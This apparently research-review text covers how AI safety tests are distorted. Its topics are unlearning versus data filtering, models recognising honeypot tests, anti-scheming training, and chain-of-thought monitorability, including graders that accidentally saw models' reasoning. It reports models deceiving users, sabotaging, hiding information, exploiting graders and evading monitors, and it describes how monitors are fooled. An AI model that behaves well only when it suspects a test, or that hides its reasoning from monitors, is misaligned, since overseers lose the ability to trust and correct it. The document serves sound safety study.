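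### Unlearning: knowledge that comes back

Even a helpful-only model with no filters may fail a test while the relevant knowledge remains in its weights. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for removing knowledge from a model. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should differ only by chance from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that approximates it.

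They started with facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of different historical events, and used unlearning on all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event can't teach a model the year of an unrelated one, so if it did well on the 157, it must have known those answers all along. They measured this with a ratio:

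recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One trained the model to do worse on the chosen facts, another disrupted its internal activity on the chosen subjects, and the third taught it wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent in every case where unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact. In one experiment, stronger unlearning reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 25 percent, yet retraining still brought back much of what the model had supposedly forgotten.

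Made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before, were easier to remove. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent. A researcher who tests unlearning only on recently learned facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger caution that their test can show that knowledge remains but cannot prove that it is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

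### Filtering: knowledge the model never had

The alternative to unlearning is to filter the training data. In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter such large datasets and repeat pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch to find out what filtering could achieve. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

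Their filter searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of the documents that contained at least two of the terms, so that the researchers could keep harmless ones. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The researchers also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data.

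The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. On the standard set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, almost as much as the unfiltered model's 50 percent, so a model could appear to have dangerous knowledge without having any. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which a model never saw the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had not noticeably reduced their general knowledge.

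So far, this resembles the result of successful unlearning, and a method called circuit breaking did about as well. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful subjects no longer produce the internal activity they used to. The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted much longer than models with circuit breaking alone. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

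This result comes much closer to evidence of inability than a low score alone. A model with hidden knowledge and a model without that knowledge will both fail the original test, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. After retraining, the first should recover quickly, as the unlearned Llama models did, while the second has to learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues retrained on text about the same subject as the test, so a sharp rise in scores could have come from either recovered knowledge or new learning. Because the filtered models improved little despite extensive retraining, hidden knowledge is an unlikely explanation for their low scores.

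But a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given the abstract. A model with web search might get the missing information in the same way, although the researchers point out that a person with web search could also find it without the model.

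Each round of retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which a modest laboratory could afford. The experiment does not show what ten or a hundred times as much retraining would achieve. The questions tested factual knowledge, but making a weapon also requires planning, laboratory skill and the ability to recover from mistakes. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

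O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the gaps in their models' knowledge to the filter because they had also trained the same model on unfiltered data. A company that filters the data for its largest model would have to pay for a second full training run to make the same comparison. By August 2025, several companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked that the filtering had worked.

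## Safety training that helps a model recognise tests

Filters and refusals mostly distort tests of what a model can do. Tests of how a model chooses to behave have another weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Some safety training strengthens it, so test results can improve more than behaviour in real use.

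### How a scenario gives itself away

Researchers call invented dilemmas like Anthropic's blackmail test *honeypots*, because they give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In a typical honeypot, the model has a job at a made-up company, with access to a folder of emails and a tool for deleting files. According to the emails, an inspection is about to expose the model's misconduct, and for a few hours nobody will be logging what it does.

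A developer whose model fails in honeypots can generate thousands more and reward the model for resisting temptation. But these scenarios also share signs that they are staged. A language model usually wrote them, the wrongdoing is unusually convenient, and the emails contain only the facts that the plot requires. If the training includes no temptations in more ordinary settings, the model can earn the reward either by becoming more honest in general or by learning to be honest when a scenario looks staged. The second outcome would be the counterpart of conditional misalignment, as when GPT-4o learned to misbehave on questions that mentioned fishing.

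Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tempting situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of a developer's test scenarios, it will misbehave in 2 percent of the full set. Training that raises recognition to 96 percent lowers the measured rate to 0.4 percent, a fifth of what it was, even though the model still misbehaves in 10 percent of the tempting situations it takes to be real.

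The developer might try to correct the original 2 percent by discarding every trial in which the model mentions a test. Suppose the model mentions it in only half of the trials where it recognises one. Out of 100 trials, the developer discards 40 and keeps 60. The model silently recognised 40 of those 60 as tests and took the other 20 to be real. Two failures in 60 trials is a rate of 3.3 percent, a third of the true figure.

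### Stated and internal awareness

Stated awareness is the easier kind to measure. A grader, usually another model, counts the transcripts in which the tested model wrote, in its answer or its reasoning, that it might be in a test. The count depends heavily on the scenarios, so it is useful mainly for comparing models on the same scenarios. Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures how well the model can tell the difference when asked, which may have little to do with how often it raises the subject unprompted.

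Researchers measure internal awareness by looking for a pattern in the model's activity that corresponds to being in a test. One method is to run the model on two nearly identical prompts, one describing an AI in a test and the other an AI in an ordinary conversation, and take the difference in activity. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into millions of components called features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a label such as "fake or suspicious content" is an interpretation and may be wrong.

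Researchers can then subtract this pattern, called a vector, from the model's activity while it works through a scenario. If they have interpreted the vector correctly, this *steering* makes the model less likely to treat the scenario as a test. An increase in misbehaviour then suggests that the model had misbehaved less because it recognised the test. But a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also try vectors unrelated to tests.

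### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 trials that tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. But it was much more likely than earlier Claude models to remark that it might be in a test.

Outside testers also saw the model suspect that it was being tested. In AISI's scenarios, it raised the possibility unprompted 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that it referred unambiguously to being tested 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

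Yet when AISI asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. Anthropic thinks the ability may have existed from early in fine-tuning, and that further training made it more prominent.

The model's internal activity supports this interpretation. Anthropic compared an early snapshot with the finished model on 100 honeypots very similar to ones it had used in training. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" had grown more than any other. The researchers measured it only on the scenario text, so the model's own remarks about tests cannot explain the increase. The features hardly changed on random pretraining documents. Anthropic cannot fully explain the growing awareness, but expects it is related to broader safety training, which had come to cover behaviour much like that in the tests.

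Steering showed that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. On the 100 honeypots, the unaltered model said more than 80 percent of the time that it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors related to tests or fiction, one at a time. Suppressing any of them reduced the remarks about testing. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some vectors, rose to between 1 and 5 percent for most of the others, and reached 8 or 9 percent at most. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour.

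Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios, so recognising tests probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement between the two models. The 8 or 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic tuned the steering to have the largest effect possible without garbling the output, so a typical effect is smaller. But steering may not have completely removed the model's recognition of tests.

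On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the model said every time that it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved on one or a few of the 50. By the rule of three, no failures in 50 trials is compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to 6 percent, so the rise could be due to chance. On a test about financial crime, where the model mentioned testing only 10 percent of the time, steering produced no misbehaviour.

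With some vectors suppressed, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. The finished model did not, so the later training must have improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Training also made the model more aware of being tested, and the ordinary test score reflected both changes.

In one honeypot, the finished model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the vector that represents testing, the model deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, as in the invented example, though this is a single case and the steering could instead have damaged the model. Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, in 1,000 responses from the early snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a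 test, the features linked to fakery and fiction predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance.

Making the scenarios more realistic had a smaller effect in the same direction. In Anthropic's automated audits, one model, the auditor, plays users and tools while investigating a second model. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a third to reject the auditor's least plausible messages. This cut evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5 percent.

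When steering did make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. The researchers found no sign that it had been trying to fool them, and suspect that recognising a test reminds it of its ethical principles. This would be reassuring about the model's motives, but its test score would still overstate how well it behaves in real situations, which would not provide the reminder.

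### Taking the test-like data out

For Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later, Anthropic removed the parts of training it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. Instead of training the model on prompts resembling honeypots, it used something much like the advice training that Kutasov and colleagues describe. Anthropic added nothing to discourage the model from noticing tests. Penalising remarks about tests might have removed the remarks without stopping the model from recognising tests.

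At first the change appeared to work. AISI tested an early snapshot in scenarios about sabotaging safety research and found that it mentioned testing 12.7 percent of the time without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the snapshot was two or three percentage points better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. As training continued, the model mentioned testing more often, and it ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5.

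Anthropic cannot fully explain the increase but suspects that it came partly from another kind of safety training, which taught the model to reason more carefully about why a user might be making a request. One possible reason for a request designed to provoke a bad response is that the user is testing the model. If Anthropic is right, developers cannot avoid the problem just by keeping test-like scenarios out of the training data, because the same reasoning helps a model detect both malicious users and tests.

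Awareness of being tested seemed to matter less to this model's behaviour. In the automated audits, suppressing it modestly increased the mildly concerning behaviour that the model already showed, but produced nothing new or extreme. Random features had similar but weaker effects, so part of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. Steering did not change the results for research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Blackmail increased slightly under some of the awareness vectors but not under the random ones.

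On tests for deceiving users and for sycophancy, several of the vectors made the model behave worse and some made it behave better, but random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. Anthropic concludes that awareness is unlikely to have a severe effect on the results of these two tests. Suppressing awareness, like suppressing refusal, made no significant difference to the model's scores on questions about laboratory work, so there was no sign that the model had been holding back on them.

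Anthropic judges the overall effect to be noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but it used somewhat different vectors and tests for the two models, and their training differed in many other ways. A stronger experiment would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether their training includes honeypots. The existing results are consistent with the idea that test-like training made good behaviour depend on the model recognising a test, but they do not prove it.

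Opus 4.5 may also have come to recognise the scenarios in a way that the vectors did not capture. Between an early snapshot and the final model, a feature for "narrative storytelling prose" was among the fastest-growing on each of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the tests as stories or role-play with little at stake, though it considers the meaning unclear. In another experiment, researchers had the model write the user's next message at the end of such transcripts. It sometimes wrote that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.

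Anthropic no longer relies on these three tests as its main evidence about such risks, because models so often recognise them as tests. Recent Claude models' perfect blackmail scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, even for Opus 4.5, which was not trained on similar prompts.

### Training against scheming

Also in September 2025, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reported a joint study with OpenAI on training models not to *scheme*, that is, not to secretly pursue goals of their own. The researchers used covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

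Deliberative alignment teaches a model to recall a written set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others tell the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply with the principles. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that other researchers had built independently. These covered different kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

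| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Stated awareness before | Stated awareness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold on tests quite unlike the training, which is strong evidence of a general effect by the standard of most experiments in this field. But Apollo Research points out that a model trained against scheming may either stop scheming or learn to hide it better, and these two results look the same from outside. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because the model also stated more often that it was being tested.

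Researchers edited o3's reasoning to test whether its awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became less frequent when they inserted reasoning about being in a test and more frequent when they removed it. Such reasoning therefore influenced o3's behaviour, rather than just appearing when it would have behaved well anyway. In one scenario, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, and an honest grade would supposedly keep it from release. It sometimes answered honestly only because it worked out that the scenario was a test.

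Stated awareness of being tested cannot alone explain most of the improvement in o3. After the training, o3 stated this awareness in an additional 2.2 percent of samples, while its covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if each of those additional samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only about a sixth of the drop. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives a little over half. Recognition that the models did not state could account for more, but these figures do not measure it. The models also sometimes took the covert action after correctly guessing the purpose of the test, and they often guessed wrong.

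OpenAI also measured deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The training cut the rate by more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, but this was a much smaller relative reduction than on the scheming tests. OpenAI used a different method here, so the two results are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand the gap. One possible explanation is that the scheming tests were easier to recognise.

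Training for capabilities can also make a model more aware of being tested. In an experimental reinforcement learning run intended only to improve capabilities, with no safety training, stated awareness rose from 2.0 percent at an early checkpoint to 20.6 percent at a late one, a far larger increase than the anti-scheming training produced. A developer who removed every honeypot from its safety training might therefore still produce a model that recognises tests.

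Apollo Research also tried the method on a version of o4-mini that the researchers had trained to sabotage its successor. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed this hidden goal, but further red-teaming still found cases in which the model broke its principles to pursue it. This model had not learned to resist retraining, so a truly scheming model might be harder to correct.

### Mistaking the auditor for an attacker

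Safety training that doesn't involve honeypots can also interfere with a test. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or other material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which is an important protection for any model that browses the web. But auditors also show a model invented material to see how it responds.

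During the development of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave an early version a search tool and asked what it was curious about. The model searched for news about research into the inner workings of AI models. The auditor returned made-up reports that Anthropic had shut down its own team in this field amid a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see the search results. It ignored them and gave a cheerful summary of progress in the field, drawn from what it already knew. Anthropic describes this as the most concerning example of deception it saw while training the model.

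The researchers traced it to training against prompt injection. While the model read the results, a feature for prompt injections became active, then one for ignoring them. As the model answered, features that the researchers labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" also became active. The same combination appeared in some ordinary training transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. Anthropic had the model write 30 analyses of the search transcript, and 12 mentioned that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

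In a second case, a badly formatted result from the auditor's simulated computer gave the model two versions of the same file. One contained harmless tips, and the other explained how to escape containment and avoid retraining. The model told the user only about the tips.

Anthropic found no evidence of a wider tendency to conceal things, and developers sometimes want a model to stay silent about an injection. But the episode makes a test of honesty hard to interpret. The auditor wanted to learn what the model would tell a user about bad news, and instead saw how it handled search results it took to be an attack. The model might have reported genuine news of a scandal, or it might have dismissed that too.

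Good results can be ambiguous in the same way. In one of Anthropic's tests, a business instructs the model to mislead its customers. During Opus 4.5's training, features for injected instructions were among those that grew most on this test. The model may have learned to decline because the instructions resembled an attack, rather than because the deception would harm someone. If so, its good score would be weak evidence of how it treats a dishonest instruction that looks routine.

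### Gains that recognition does not easily explain

Some of the improvements also appear in tests that give a model little to recognise. To test Opus 4.5 for sycophancy, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had gone along with grandiose or supernatural beliefs. The new model wrote its own replies at 260 points in those conversations. Real people had written the messages in earnest, so they had none of the clues that a simulated user leaves. Anthropic believes that better scores on this test probably reflect real changes in behaviour, though possibly only in conversations of this kind. There is similar evidence for anti-scheming training, which halved deception in OpenAI's production-like chats.

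AISI built a setting for coding agents that closely resembled real use. On harmless tasks, models struggled to distinguish its transcripts from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged research in any of AISI's tasks. AISI still warned that evaluation awareness complicated its results, and the comparison with real sessions did not cover the sabotage scenarios.

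Early use inside the company also gave Anthropic some reassurance about Sonnet 4.5. A monitor checked roughly a tenth of the model's actions while staff used it for ordinary engineering. It found no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models and no attempts to hide such behaviour. This is good evidence about ordinary engineering, but that work seldom puts a model in the extreme situations that developers worry about most, such as one where it could avoid being replaced by deleting a file. These situations are hard to observe in real use, and developers struggle to create convincing versions of them for tests.

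### Better recognition in 2026

By May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, models had become better at telling real transcripts from synthetic ones. AISI tested Opus 4.8 on real transcripts and synthetic reproductions of the same tasks, and it told them apart correctly 79 percent of the time. Opus 4.7 had scored 68 percent, and the more capable Mythos Preview had also scored 79 percent. Because the tasks were the same, Opus 4.8 must have relied on subtler clues than an implausible scenario.

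Opus 4.8's unprompted remarks about testing did not closely match its ability to recognise tests. On AISI's main sabotage test, it mentioned testing 26.3 percent of the time, up from 21.7 percent for Opus 4.7. On a second test, in which the model had to continue an act of sabotage already under way, the figure fell from 3.4 to 1.2 percent. Anyone who used these remarks to judge whether the newer model was better at recognising tests would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

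Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily recognised its fully simulated audits, even though the company had worked much harder to make them realistic than most test designers do. The model had more trouble recognising audits built from real coding sessions, but these contained very little invented text. Internal measurements still showed a difference between these audits and real sessions. About 30 percent of the audits scored at or below the median real session for evaluation awareness, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected of perfect imitations.

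Steering again had a moderate effect. In 200 scenarios, suppressing any of three awareness vectors made Opus 4.8 behave worse. Notably, it deceived more, cooperated more with misuse and left out important facts more often. In many of the worst cases, the model noticed a problem while reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer. Control vectors, taken from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, mostly had weaker effects in the same direction, but one reduced remarks about testing just as much. All the steering also made the model's output somewhat lower in quality. Anthropic concludes only tentatively that awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

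Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June. Anthropic reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects of this awareness on behaviour have been modest. But that finding covers only particular models and tests, so a developer would have to repeat the steering experiments on each new model to rely on it.

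A model can also recognise a test without saying so in what it writes. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8 and used an experimental tool to translate the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5 percent of the episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader or a scoring rubric although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In 0.5 percent of the episodes, including those where one had been mentioned, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic is not yet fully confident in the tool, and thinks the 5 percent figure may be too low because it examined only 50 points in each episode.

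## Training that reaches the reasoning text monitors read

Anthropic needed an experimental tool to find thoughts about graders that Opus 4.8 had not put into words. Developers usually rely on the simpler method of reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Many of the remarks about being in a test came from this text. It is some of the best evidence developers have about why a model did something, but only if training has not taught the model how its reasoning should look. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training.

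### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

A model that is going to cheat on a task often plans how in its chain of thought, where a *monitor*, usually another model, can read it. Guan, Wang and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using coding tasks that no model could complete honestly, so a model whose code passed the tests must have subverted them. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that its trick was "arguably cheating". In another, it cheated, told the user it had made the fix, and gave no sign of the deception in its reasoning. Across the paper's full set of evaluations, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses such monitors to catch reward hacking and to watch agents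 working inside the company.

The reasoning text is an incomplete record, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its own reasoning fully and accurately. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, the company claims only that if a subject is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it, because such thinking has to pass through the text. Less demanding misbehaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may not need much written reasoning.

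A stated plan to cheat is strong evidence against a model, while reasoning without one is weaker evidence in its favour. How much weaker depends on how often cheating models write down their plans. Suppose they do so 80 percent of the time and honest models never write such a plan. Reasoning without such a plan is then five times as likely from an honest model as from a cheating one (1 divided by 0.2). If training lowers the 80 percent to 20, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the absence of a plan is very little evidence that the model is honest.

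In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that training a model to produce reasoning that passes a chain-of-thought monitor can leave it misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could evade a monitor that the company uses to look for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. The model rewrote transcripts of reward hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but every hack still drew enough flags to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor, but training against a monitor would give a model far more than 50 attempts.

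### Scoring monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French to a monitor that doesn't know French and so can't use the reasoning. The reasoning need not be complete. Guan and colleagues point out that a model can leave "2×2=4" out of a long multiplication without misleading a monitor that also knows it.

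To score a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know what the model did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds:

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, a cybersecurity question might come with a warning that the developer will not release a model with advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If the model now gives more wrong answers, the warning must be the cause, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning.
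- Process tests use problems with very few routes to the right answer, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. When the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did, like the impossible coding tasks.

The score, which they call g-mean², is

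g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. (Intervention tests use an adapted version.) A monitor that catches 80 percent of the first kind and clears 95 percent of the second scores 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

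Unlike F1, a more familiar measure, the g-mean² score doesn't depend on how common the bad behaviour is. A monitor that correctly classifies 99 percent of the bad cases and 99 percent of the good ones has a g-mean² of 0.98 whether half the cases are bad or one in 100 is. Its F1 score is 0.99 in the first situation but only 0.66 in the second. Anyone using F1 to compare two models could therefore conclude that the better-behaved one was harder to monitor.

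A steady score means little unless the tests are known to detect declines. Guan and colleagues checked this by training simple models with planted flaws to obscure their reasoning, and the tests caught them. The researchers also found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially lower the score, even in the largest runs they examined.

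The tests work only on behaviour that the model still shows. In one large training run, the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to drop. Guan and colleagues later explained that the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose. The test was counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate, and these had no plan behind them for the monitor to find.

OpenAI's correction resembles a held-out test. The researchers collect 30 answers to each problem with the intervention and 30 without. They use 60 percent of each set to decide whether the problem shows a real effect and the other 40 percent to compute the score, so that answers that qualify a problem by chance don't also inflate its score. If fewer than 10 percent of the problems qualify, OpenAI reports no score. This happened from about step 600 in the run with the apparent drop, so the correction removed a false alarm but left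 OpenAI with no measurement of whether a monitor would catch deliberate underperformance in the later versions.

### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in its risk update that a technical error had given reward code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had gone unnoticed during the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the 8 percent figure for all three models in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), its assessment of a similar incident at OpenAI.

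Anthropic had made related mistakes before. During the training of Opus 4.6, a separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end. The company found that error earlier and reported it in the model's system card. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped clear up the misunderstanding.

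In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the larger error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. It still saw a low risk that training had distorted its alignment tests, and it had moderate confidence that its monitoring would work in most situations. These conclusions did not rest mainly on the chain of thought. In the same document, Anthropic warns that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect attempts to do harm.

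An experiment for Anthropic's system card tested whether the model had learned to hide information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 9,000 mathematics transcripts with the original reasoning, and another copy on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. If the original wording had contained a code, paraphrasing would have destroyed it, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies performed about equally well, which is good evidence against a hidden code, at least in mathematics. But a model that leaves information out of its reasoning would produce the same result, and Anthropic notes that the model may not always state what a monitor needs to know.

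The SHADE-Arena test comes closer to measuring omission. In it, a model is told to carry out an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could reason at length, they mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged it. Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task. The model completed 4 to 5 percent of side tasks undetected, compared with 0 to 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and under 1 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

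Exposure would be a poor explanation for this difference if graders had seen the reasoning of all three models equally often, but later figures suggest that they had not. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes estimates that Anthropic published in August of how many episodes with exposed reasoning it had actually trained on. The share was 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview but only 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These estimates may not have been calculated the same way as the April figure.

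According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as measured by SHADE-Arena, although it sees no sign that the model's reasoning became less faithful. The newer estimates fit that conclusion better than the April ones. But Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6, and greater capability might by itself make a model better at hiding information, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of the exposure from the effect of capability.

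The August estimates are lower bounds. Anthropic admits it previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources". According to a news report carried by Webull, an investment platform, new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1 percent of episodes.

### Whether the graders used what they saw

Safety researchers disagreed about how much the Anthropic error mattered. Some argued that on computer, office and science tasks, the reward depends only on whether the model finished the job. For example, a program that checks a spreadsheet for the right total gives the same score whatever the model was thinking. Even if the program receives the model's reasoning as input, training cannot teach the model to change that reasoning when it never affects the reward.

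Others replied that many graders are models instructed to assess more than the result. For example, a developer may ask a grader to check an episode against the developer's general rules for good behaviour, and that grader would mark down a stated intention to break them. Even a grader told to check only for completion might give a lower score after reading that the model being trained planned to cheat.

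Anthropic's account partly supports the second view. Anthropic reports that in some cases the exposed reasoning reached preference models, which "would have applied some supervision" to it. The company does not say how many, so the 8 percent is best read as the share of episodes where harm was possible.

A developer could settle much of the dispute by taking finished episodes, replacing only the reasoning, and running the reward code again. If the scores changed by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning was affecting the reward.

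An exposure is easier to find when it affects more episodes. Someone who read the grader's input for 100 randomly chosen episodes would almost certainly find an error that affects 8 percent of all episodes, but would have at most a 1 percent chance of finding one as rare as the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

### The OpenAI disclosure

To find such errors, OpenAI built an automated system that detects when graders have access to the chain of thought, and scanned its past training runs. In May 2026, it disclosed that graders had had this access during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the episodes. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably not done much damage. It showed a draft of the disclosure to Redwood Research, whose review sets out the evidence.

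First, OpenAI compared the affected graders with versions that could not see the reasoning. They agreed about as often as a pair of graders that both couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different wording in their instructions. Seeing the reasoning therefore had no easily measured effect on the reward.

Second, OpenAI tracked the g-mean² score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the exposure had made no difference to the score. This result is stronger evidence, because the score could stay steady in a single run if something else offset a small loss. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

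OpenAI also ran experiments in which it graded models' reasoning on purpose. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and none substantially changed the measured features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those features but notes that others might change after much less training.

### What the comparison could have missed

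Redwood Research concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The results rule out a large effect, which had been a real possibility. The remaining concern is effects too small or too rare for these methods to detect.

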